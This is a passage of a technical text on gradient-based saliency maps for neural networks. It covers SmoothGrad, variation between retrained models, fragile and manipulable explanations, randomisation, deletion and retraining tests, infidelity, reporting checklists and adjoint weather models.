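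### Why saliency maps look noisy

Saliency maps of photographs often have bright specks scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues thought these specks were more likely to be meaningless local variation in the gradient, of the kind in their plot, than a sign that the network relies on scattered pixels. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that ReLUs pass on irrelevant background features, which then receive gradients of their own.

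If someone adds invisible noise to the photograph, specks caused by local variation should move, but specks caused by background features can stay where they are. If the network relies on the speckled pixels, changing them visibly should change its output.

Kim and colleagues tested the first account on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They covered the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network on these images. Its test accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were not zero on the patch. Since the patch contained no information about the class, they concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

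This is convincing if the map is supposed to show which pixels are informative, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong about sensitivity. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that helps to detect a ship can also respond to random pixels in a corner. Changing those pixels may have changed the logits, and replacing the patch with a different one would have tested this. In their later quantitative comparison, Kim and colleagues used the same patch for every image. The corner then never varies during training, so training doesn't penalize the network for responding to changes there. The second microphone in the earlier example also had a large and correct derivative, although it carried no information about the voice.

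To test their own explanation, Kim and colleagues blanked out activations inside the network for 100 photographs and measured how far the correct logit exceeded the highest other logit. Blanking out activations from the object had a larger effect than blanking out those from the background. Yet the layers seemed to pass on both kinds about equally often, as their explanation predicts. They based the second finding on looking at pictures of the activations and left the counting to future work.

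Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, blocks the backward pass at any unit where the product of activation and gradient falls below a threshold. The maps look much cleaner, but the method changes the chain rule, so its result is no longer a derivative of the model. We also can't infer the cause of the specks from the cleaner maps, since blocking most of the units would remove many kinds of speck.

### Averaging over noisy copies

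If local variation causes the specks, averaging over nearby inputs should remove them. SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages:

(1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ),

where εₖ is the noise in copy k. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. These settings are still in use: *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends 5–20% and about 50 copies.

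The average has an exact meaning. Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the blurred model, whose output is the average output of f over all possible noisy copies of x. If one feature changes by h, then

[f_σ(x + h) − f_σ(x)]/h = E{[f(x + ε + h) − f(x + ε)]/h}.

As h shrinks, the ratio inside the average approaches the derivative of f at x + ε. The only exceptions are the kinks, which random noise hits with probability zero. In a ReLU network the ratio also never exceeds the steepest slope, so we can take the limit inside the average. This gives

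∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)],

which means that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the blurred model.

Like completeness for integrated gradients, this identity requires a function without jumps. For a step from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad returns zero, although the blurred step has a positive slope. Sarpong and Commey's conditions for the identity don't exclude such a step.

The identity fails if we take absolute values before averaging. For x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the derivative averages to 1 over many ripples, which is the slope of the underlying line. Its absolute value averages to 6.4 because positive and negative slopes no longer cancel.

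With several features, the average of absolute values may not be the gradient of any function. In a true gradient, the derivative of the first entry with respect to x₂ equals the derivative of the second entry with respect to x₁. For f = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so averaging absolute values gives (m(x₂), m(x₁)), where m(t) is the average of |t + ε|. The slope of m increases steadily from −1 to 1, so these two derivatives differ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

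A program can still use absolute values to draw the picture if it takes them after averaging. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values made maps of ImageNet photographs clearer. They suggest that the gradient's sign often depends on the surroundings, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.

### Choosing the noise width and the number of copies

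For the rippled line we can calculate the effect of smoothing exactly. Averaging cos(1000(x + ε)) over Gaussian noise multiplies cos(1000x) by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), so the smoothed derivative is

1 + 10 exp(−(1000σ)²/2) cos(1000x).

| Noise width σ | Lowest derivative | Highest derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 11 |
| 0.0005 | −7.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | −5.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.002 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

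Noise with a width of 0.0005 hardly smooths the derivative because it rarely reaches the other side of a ripple. At 0.005, the noise covers several ripples, and only the slope of the line remains.

The last row assumes an unlimited number of copies. With noise this wide, a copy can land anywhere in the ripple, so a single derivative has a standard deviation of 10/√2 ≈ 7.1. Averaging 50 derivatives reduces this to 7.1/√50 = 1.0, which is as large as the true slope. About one run in six would return a negative slope, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. For a single feature, computing the output at x − 0.05 and x + 0.05 and dividing the difference by 0.1 takes much less computation. It gives the slope to within 0.2 with two forward passes.

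The recommendation of 50 copies comes from looking at maps of photographs, and it doesn't guarantee an accurate value at any particular pixel. The error can be estimated by dividing the standard deviation of the copies' gradients by the square root of the number of copies. VarGrad, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies, which is most of this calculation.

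Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, explain the choice of noise width in terms of shattered gradients. The noise must be wide enough to reach many linear pieces of the network, so that the random differences between their gradients cancel, but narrow enough for the noisy copies to remain relevant to the original image. They found that choosing the width separately for each image worked much better than using a constant width. But they chose each width to optimise the same scores they used to judge the maps, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

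### What smoothing loses

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of f_σ, not of the model that makes the predictions. Suppose an alarm's output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the temperature goes from 20.0 to 20.1 °C and is flat everywhere else. At 20.05 °C the derivative is 10, but smoothing with a width of 1 °C reduces it to 0.40. At 21 °C the derivative is 0, and smoothing raises it to 0.25. Someone who wants to know whether a faulty thermometer could trigger the alarm at 20.05 °C needs the original gradient, because its steep slope means that a small error in the reading can change the output substantially.

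With images, the noisy copies may also be unlike the images the network normally processes. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) compared a ResNet-50 network's activations near the output for natural photographs and for copies with added noise, and found that the two sets did not match well. Averaging gradients over such copies therefore partly describes how the network handles noisy images.

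Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on images with random noise and random changes of brightness, and the SmoothGrad maps got worse. They think this happened because the network had learned to ignore the noise. Smilkov and colleagues had reported the opposite. Their maps were clearest when they trained the network with noise and then smoothed the maps. The disagreement remains open because both groups judged the maps by looking at examples, and Luo and colleagues changed the brightness as well.

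Maps that look clearer don't necessarily rank the pixels better. Kim and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, trained new networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images and measured their accuracy. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.554 for SmoothGrad, 0.557 for the plain gradient and 0.556 for a random ranking.

### Variation between retrained models

Smoothing the gradient at one input can't remove differences between models. Two training runs with the same data and architecture usually start from different random weights and process the examples in a different order. The resulting networks can be equally accurate but have very different gradients at the same image.

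Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. All had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they calculated the mean μ of the 30 logit gradients and the standard deviation s of each entry, then divided the norm of μ by the norm of s to get a signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the shared part of the gradient is as large as the typical deviation from it.

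The average ratio was 0.59, so the deviations were 70% larger than the shared part. Across three architectures and two datasets, the average ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. Random gradients would have given about 1/√30 ≈ 0.18, so the copies' gradients were partly shared. For a photograph with a ratio of 0.59, the gradients of two copies would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.26. In some photographs, the regions with large gradients hardly overlapped between copies.

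Both sources of randomness contributed. In a separate comparison, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83 when every copy started from the same weights and only the training order varied. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, wider layers raised the ratio and extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or other non-linear operations lowered it sharply. Yet replacing the ReLUs in one large network with smooth functions made no qualitative difference, so the kinks in ReLUs are probably not the main cause of the variation.

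Some of the disagreement may also have no effect on the predictions. Woerl and colleagues differentiated single logits, and the part common to all the logits could vary from copy to copy. Comparing the gradients of logit differences would remove this shared part.

More elaborate methods helped only a little. Woerl and colleagues obtained ratios between 0.58 and 0.74 with integrated gradients alone, and between 0.47 and 0.88 when they added SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM, applied near the network's output, was much more consistent, with ratios from 0.82 to 3.17, but its maps are much coarser.

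Averaging the gradients of n retrained models improves the ratio by a factor of √n, which is about 5.5 for 30 models and 7 for 50. Averaging over 30 ResNet18 copies would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. The average gradient equals the gradient of the average logit, so it is the right gradient for a system that averages the logits of all 30 models before choosing a class.

The gradient averaged over many copies of a network is the wrong one for explaining a decision made by only one of them. If a hospital uses a single network, that network's gradient correctly describes its local sensitivity, however much the gradients of 29 other copies differ. Woerl and colleagues had a different purpose in mind, such as finding out which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, and for that a pattern that appears in one copy and disappears in the next is poor evidence. Averaging doesn't correct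 errors that all the copies share, including those due to the dataset, the architecture or saturation. Training 30 copies of a large model is also rarely affordable.

### Curvature and fragile maps

An input gradient can also differ greatly between two inputs that give almost the same output. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50x₂², whose gradient is (1, 100x₂). At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first feature seems to matter. At (0, 0.02) the output is only 0.02 higher, but the gradient is (1, 2), and the second feature now has the larger derivative.

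A small change d to the input changes the gradient by about Hd, where H is the Hessian. If d is perpendicular to the gradient, the first-order change in the output is zero, but Hd can still be large. With many features, there are many such directions. Changes too small to see can also add up across an image. Moving each of 150,528 pixel values by 1/255 of its range gives a step with a Euclidean length of 388/255 ≈ 1.5, which can be long enough for the gradient to change direction considerably.

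In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes of this kind that altered the saliency map most, while limiting how much each pixel could change and keeping the predicted class the same. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found pairs of images that look identical to a person and have the same label but very different maps. They found the same problem with integrated gradients. They are particularly concerned about medicine, where a doctor might use a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

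Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps resemble an arbitrary target picture while keeping the network's output nearly constant. They also derived a limit on how much a map can change. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, moving along it doesn't turn the gradient. If it curves like a circle of radius R, moving a distance s along it turns the gradient by s/R radians. For R = 0.1 and s = 0.05, that is half a radian, or about 29 degrees. The limit for a network is likewise proportional to the surface's curvature and to the distance along it between the two inputs.

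This is why smoothing makes maps harder to manipulate, as Dombrowski and colleagues propose. Blurring the rippled line with a width of 0.005 reduces its second derivative from a peak of 10,000 to about 0.04. Some training methods, such as adversarial training, can reduce the curvature of the model itself.

The gradients before and after such a change are both correct for their own inputs, but it is a mistake to apply either one to a whole neighbourhood. The problem isn't limited to gradients or to deliberate manipulation. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding random noise to images of handwritten digits changed the explanations considerably but barely changed the predicted probability. Some of the largest changes were in LIME and occlusion, which alter parts of the input and don't use gradients.

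### Measuring the spread

A single map doesn't show how stable it is, so the calculation has to be repeated. The simplest check is to make perhaps 20 copies of the input with differences that shouldn't matter, such as ordinary camera noise, and compute the plain gradient at each. The output also needs to be recorded, because if it changes substantially, the copies are not equivalent for the model and a change in the gradient is unsurprising.

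To measure how similar two maps are, Ghorbani and colleagues used their rank correlation and the number of features that appear among the top k in both. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses structural similarity, a score designed for comparing images, to measure how much random input noise changes a map. The overlap of the top features is the most useful measure when someone will act on only a few of them. For a single feature, the standard deviation of its derivative is enough.

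Random noise tests only typical changes, so a map that passes can still be open to manipulation.

SmoothGrad should also be rerun with a different random seed, which determines the noise the computer generates. Any difference between the runs is sampling error, and it should halve when the number of noisy copies quadruples. Variation that remains when the input and the noise width both change slightly comes from the model. If the average changes steadily as the width increases, no single width gives the definitive smoothed gradient, and the report should include results for several widths.

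Retraining is necessary only when the conclusion is about the data or about models of this kind in general. Comparing even five retrained copies can reveal that a pattern arose by chance in one training run. Averaging over noisy inputs doesn't reduce the spread between copies, and averaging over models may not reduce the spread between nearby inputs, so the two should be reported separately.

For the rippled line, with 50 copies and a noise width of 0.005, a suitable report would be "average derivative 1.0, standard deviation across nearby inputs 7.1, sampling error 1.0". A reader can see that the sign of the slope is still uncertain, because the sampling error is as large as the average.

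## Testing whether a gradient map describes the model

An edge detector marks the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model, and its output is perfectly repeatable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this output can look very much like a saliency map. A map can therefore be clear and stable yet contain no information about the network. Detecting this requires tests that involve the model. The test that takes the least computation needs only a few extra backward passes, while the one that takes the most requires training about a hundred new networks, so it makes sense to run them in that order.

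### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network's maps with those it produced after they replaced its weights with random numbers. They randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output and recomputing the map each time, until every layer was random. In a separate version, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others. A map that hardly changes depends little on what the network has learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network.

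In their other test, they randomly shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how the properly trained network recognises anything.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which follows the usual backward pass but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Shuffling the labels did change its maps, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

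The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients were mixed. After several stages of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. For example, suppose an image has the pixel values (0, 0, 1, 10), and randomisation changes the gradient from (3, −2, 1, 2) to (−1, 4, −2, −1). The products change from (0, 0, 1, 20) to (0, 0, −2, −10). Both non-zero products switch sign, but their ranking by absolute value stays the same because the image largely determines it. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as having passed, which leaves out the similarity in outline and absolute ranking.

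Plain gradients have a milder version of the same problem. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, randomised only the final layer of a ResNet-50. The rank correlation between the old and new gradients was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without them. The gradient can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the map shows signs. The test also requires a map to change "substantially" without specifying how low the correlation must be.

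The gap between 0.17 and 0.57 has a likely explanation. Let aₖ be the activations that enter the final layer and wₖ the weights for one class. The derivative of the logit with respect to pixel i is

Σₖ wₖ ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ.

If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance τ², the average square of this derivative is

τ² Σₖ (∂aₖ/∂xᵢ)².

The sign is random, but pixels that strongly affect the lower layers still tend to have large derivatives. Those layers are still trained, so a high correlation between absolute values may be correct. Randomising every layer removes this ambiguity.

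Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program that mistakenly differentiates the logit for "dog" instead of "cat" would pass, as would one that coloured the pixels by a checksum of the weights. Maps affected by saturation or noise can also pass. The test is best used to reject methods, and it takes so little computation that there is no good reason to skip it.

### Deleting and inserting the highest-ranked features

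Huang and Chan ran deletion and insertion tests on language models and counted how often the answer flipped. With images, researchers instead record the model's output after each deletion or insertion. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly when we delete the highest-ranked features first, and rises quickly when we start from a blank or blurred input and restore those features first.

The usual summary is the area under the curve. If the output is 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as we delete a quarter of the features at a time, the area is 0.30. If deleting features in random order makes the output fall evenly from 1 to 0, the area for random order is 0.50, and the ranking is better than chance.

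The deletion test measures how useful a gradient is for choosing what to remove. A correct gradient can do poorly on it because deletion is usually a large change. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, both derivatives are correct, but the gradient ranks the number of accounts above income, although removing income lowers the applicant's score far more.

The altered inputs are also unrealistic, so the output may fall only because the image looks strange, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about their own test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters for a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The study tested methods that use attention weights or the gradients of internal activations, and deleted patches from 116 scans in four ways. Three replaced the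 patches with values far below the normal range ("black"), values far above it ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patches from the transformer's attention calculation, so no artificial value entered the model.

The table gives the areas under the deletion curves for three of the methods and for random deletion. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
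|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random deletion, probably because the extreme values disrupted the model wherever they appeared. HiResCAM was clearly better than random deletion when the test used attention masking. Someone who tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the methods worked.

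Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swapped places when the replacement changed. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the differences between the two are tiny and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The gap between HiResCAM and random deletion changed much more. Their model was only 57% accurate, and they tested a single task.

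The class used for the map also affects the score. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, the deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Part of any score difference between a map for one class and a map that isn't specific to any class therefore comes from the difference in what the maps explain.

Deletion tests are worth running with at least two plausible replacements, and always with a random ranking for comparison. If the random ranking does as well as the map under one replacement but much worse under another, the first replacement is probably a poor choice.

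### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) addresses the problem of unrealistic inputs with a procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered training images, so that the test images resemble those it was trained on. If accuracy falls much more than it does when random pixels are deleted instead, the highest-ranked pixels matter for the task.

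*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports that several methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than a random ranking in ROAR. Plain gradients also did poorly in Kim and colleagues' retraining test on CIFAR-10.

However, retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a dataset contains a feature x₁ that determines the label and an exact copy of it, x₂. A model that computes f = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), which correctly shows that it ignores x₂. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and remain perfectly accurate. The correct gradient then gets the worst possible score, because the test measures how much information about the label remains in the data, including information the original model never used. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly identical, so this could affect real results.

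The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class. If a method always deletes the left half of cat photographs and the right half of dog photographs, the new network can tell cats from dogs by the position of the black area alone. Accuracy stays high, so the method appears to have removed nothing important.

ROAR therefore shows more about where a dataset contains information than about how a particular network uses it. The opposite procedure, keep-and-retrain, keeps only the highest-ranked features and measures how well a new network learns from them.

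### Comparing the largest gradients with the smallest

Shah and colleagues combined the two procedures to test an assumption behind most saliency maps, that features with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than features with smaller ones. They kept the top k% of pixels in every image, trained a network on the result and measured its accuracy. They then did the same for the bottom k%. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference:

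DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

If the two networks reach 80% and 60% accuracy, DiffROAR is 0.2. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

They tested four image datasets, training five times at each of about ten values of k. That takes around 100 training runs for each model. The results for networks with ordinary training were:

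| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive for every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | Mostly no better than random |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% |

DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets for adversarially trained networks, and it grew when the training allowed larger alterations to the inputs. On house numbers with k = 10%, these networks scored 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the ordinarily trained network.

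Two further checks support the result. The pattern was similar without retraining, although less consistent between architectures. It also appeared when Shah and colleagues differentiated the loss instead of the logit, so a function shared by all the logits can't explain it. But the weaknesses of retraining still apply, and nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in a real photograph.

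### Planting the answer in the data

To remove that uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same simple pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. The signal block is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

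Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left nearly all the predictions unchanged, so the networks weren't relying on its contents. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were marking places where a digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by making a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. On this version, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and left the null block almost blank, as they should if feature leakage was the cause.

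They also proved that leakage can occur in a simpler setting. In its most basic form, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

gets the sign right every time, but its gradient has a 1 in each of the first five positions and a 0 in the rest, wherever the label is. A linear model can't do any better. A network with a hidden layer could in principle highlight only the position that contains the label. However, Shah and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes whose gradient is equally large in all five positions. Under certain conditions, training leads to a classifier with the widest margin. The proof shows that one such classifier leaks, though not that all of them do.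 In an experiment, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theory predicts.

The gradient map of an adversarially trained network highlighted only the position with the label. In the sum above, moving each of the five numbers by 0.35 against the label changes the output from 1 to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75. Training against such changes favours functions that are flat near zero, which might help.

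Shah and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradients "grossly violate" the assumption about relevance, which is fair, but doesn't make the gradients wrong. In the simple example, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, even when the label is in x₁. Similarly, in the spam filter, the word "free" had a large derivative in an email that didn't contain it. Blanking the null block tests whether its present contents matter, while drawing part of a digit there would test whether the network is sensitive to changes in that block. It might well be, since it has learned to detect digits in both places.

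Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this test for text. Researchers add a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the map ranks it near the top. The second step is needed because a model may not use the planted word if an easier clue is available. The test shows how a method behaves on one kind of feature, which may not be typical of the features in the original data. When a physical equation gives the true derivatives, researchers can compare the map with them directly.

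### Infidelity

All the tests so far check a ranking or a picture. Yeh and colleagues instead check how well the numbers in a map predict changes in the output. Suppose the input changes from x to x − I. A map φ predicts that the output will fall by Iᵀφ, the dot product of the two vectors. The infidelity of the map is the mean squared error of this prediction:

INFD(φ) = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

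where the average is over a chosen distribution of changes I. A lower value is better.

The choice of changes largely decides which map wins. For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, we can compare the gradient, 0.034, with the average slope between 0 and 1, 0.993, which integrated gradients uses:

| Change in x | Actual fall | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the average slope |
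|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00035 | 0.00034 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

The gradient is more accurate for the small change, and the average slope is more accurate for the large one. If both changes are equally likely, the best single number is 0.993, because the large change produces much larger squared errors.

The best possible map for any set of changes comes from setting the derivative of the infidelity with respect to φ to zero. This gives E[IIᵀ]φ = E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))], so

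φ = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))]

whenever the inverse exists. It is ordinary least squares, with the changes as the data. Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known methods are the best map for some choice of changes. The last column applies their results to f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where each feature duplicates the other:

| Changes used in the test | Best map | Values for the example |
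|---|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient | (0, 0) |
| Setting one feature at a time to zero | The effects of removing each feature, divided by its value | (0, 0) |
| Setting the whole input to zero | Any map whose products with the input add up to the total change, including the one from integrated gradients | (½, ½), or any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| Removing random groups of features, with particular weights | Shapley values, divided by each feature's value | (½, ½) |

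Shapley values come from game theory and average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added.

Testing with tiny changes to one feature at a time can only confirm that the program computed the derivatives correctly, though this is still worth checking. Testing with larger changes measures how far the first-order approximation can be trusted.

Infidelity also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling every output and every entry of the map quadruples the infidelity. Dividing by the infidelity of an all-zero map, which predicts no change, removes this dependence. In the example above, the average slope has 770 times the infidelity of the all-zero map for the change of 0.01. The gradient has 0.93 times the all-zero map's infidelity for the change of 1, so it is hardly better than predicting no change.

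Yeh and colleagues tested maps on handwritten digits, using changes that took the image to a noisy baseline. Infidelity was 4.12 for the plain gradient and 2.75 for integrated gradients. Smoothing reduced these to 1.84 and 1.52. A map designed to minimise infidelity for these changes scored 0.51.

The ImageNet results conflict with the randomisation tests. Yeh and colleagues removed square patches and multiplied each map by the difference between the image and the baseline. Guided backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, lower than the plain gradient's 0.25, although its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomised. This may be because objects have many edges and removing an object changes the output, so an edge map can predict the change fairly well without describing how the network works.

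Maps with low infidelity can also help people tell which inputs a model uses. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of birds and frogs placed beside a caption. One network relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps from both networks and guessed which half each network used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with a map that minimised infidelity for removing either half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparison favours the last map because it was built from the same change the participants had to reason about, but it also shows the benefit of choosing changes that fit the question.

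### When the tests disagree

Different tests can rank maps differently even when the inputs and calculations are correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a constructed model with four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Because the features interact, the score is 1 if only features 1 and 2 remain, 7 if only 2 and 3 do, 6 if only 3 and 4 do, and 5 if only 1 and 4 do.

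Three maps were compared on infidelity, measured by removing one feature at a time, and on two tests of each map's top two features, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when we keep only those two features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when we remove them, so higher is better.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
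|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map scores best on one measure. The first map perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, but its top two features are the worst pair by both other measures. Measures also disagree outside constructed examples. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that a method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

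Shanklin and colleagues argue that there is no single correct measure, because a map can be read as a claim about how much the output will change, which features the prediction depends on, or which features are enough to produce it. The right test depends on how people will use the explanation.

They illustrate this with the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting an error in the applicant's credit history would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the notice is meant to help people find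 errors that matter, removing one factor at a time is a better test of it.

The appropriate test for a gradient map depends on what the map will be used for. To learn how measurement errors affect a prediction, the appropriate test is infidelity, using input changes the size of those errors. Deletion is more suitable for finding a few features worth removing, and a planted clue is more suitable for checking whether maps would reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. A gradient that fails one of these tests may still be suitable for another purpose, but someone who chooses the test after seeing the scores can easily find one that their preferred map passes.

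### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. It covers the question (the model, the output, the features and the baseline), the method (how it represents missing features, its path or sampling, its mathematical properties and its approximation error) and the evidence (a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses). A plain gradient doesn't need every item, but its units and norm need stating because they can change the numbers so much. Here is how a report might look for an imaginary classifier of cats and dogs:

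| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50; logit for "cat" minus logit for "dog" |
| Input and units | Original pixel values from 0 to 255, before normalisation |
| Display | Largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels, divided by the map's maximum |
| Norm | L2 norm over all 150,528 derivatives, before any rescaling |
| Smoothing | None; otherwise the noise width, number of copies and random seed |
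| Baseline | None; for integrated gradients, the baseline, path, number of steps and completeness error |
| Randomisation test | All layers randomised; rank correlation 0.02 with signs and 0.08 without |
| Faithfulness test | Infidelity for random changes of up to 2 units per pixel, 0.1 times that of an all-zero map |
| Stability | Rank correlation of 0.7 between maps for 20 copies with camera noise |
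| Known weaknesses | No test for saturation; one trained copy only |

A report should give the test settings as well as the scores. Saying that a map passed the randomisation test means little unless the report states whether the correlation took the gradients' signs into account, and a deletion score means little without the replacement value and the score for a random ranking. If the researchers tried several tests or settings, the report should include all of them, even those on which the map did badly.

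## Comparing a model's gradients with known derivatives

In weather and climate science, a neural network's gradients can be checked against the derivatives of the physical equations. Forecasters were computing these derivatives long before neural networks could predict the weather. Tests for image classifiers have to work without such a reference, because nobody knows the true derivative of "cat" with respect to a pixel.

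### The adjoint of a weather model

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and advances their temperature, wind and humidity in short time steps. Each step has its own Jacobian, and by the chain rule the Jacobian of a forecast with n steps is the product

J = Jₙ … J₂J₁.

Forecasters use J, the product of the Jacobians of the model's time steps, in two ways. The tangent-linear model computes Ju, which follows a small disturbance u of the initial state forward in time. The adjoint model starts with v, the gradient of a forecast quantity, such as the wind energy over a region, with respect to the final state. It multiplies v by the transpose of each step's Jacobian, working backwards from the last step to the first. The result, Jᵀv, gives the sensitivity of the forecast quantity to each variable in each cell of the initial state.

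For example, suppose a forecast has two variables and two steps, with J₁ having rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and J₂ having rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). If the forecast quantity is the second variable, v = (0, 1). Multiplying v by the transpose of J₂ gives (3, 1), and multiplying that by the transpose of J₁ gives (3, 7). Raising the second variable by 0.1 at the start therefore raises its final value by about 0.7.

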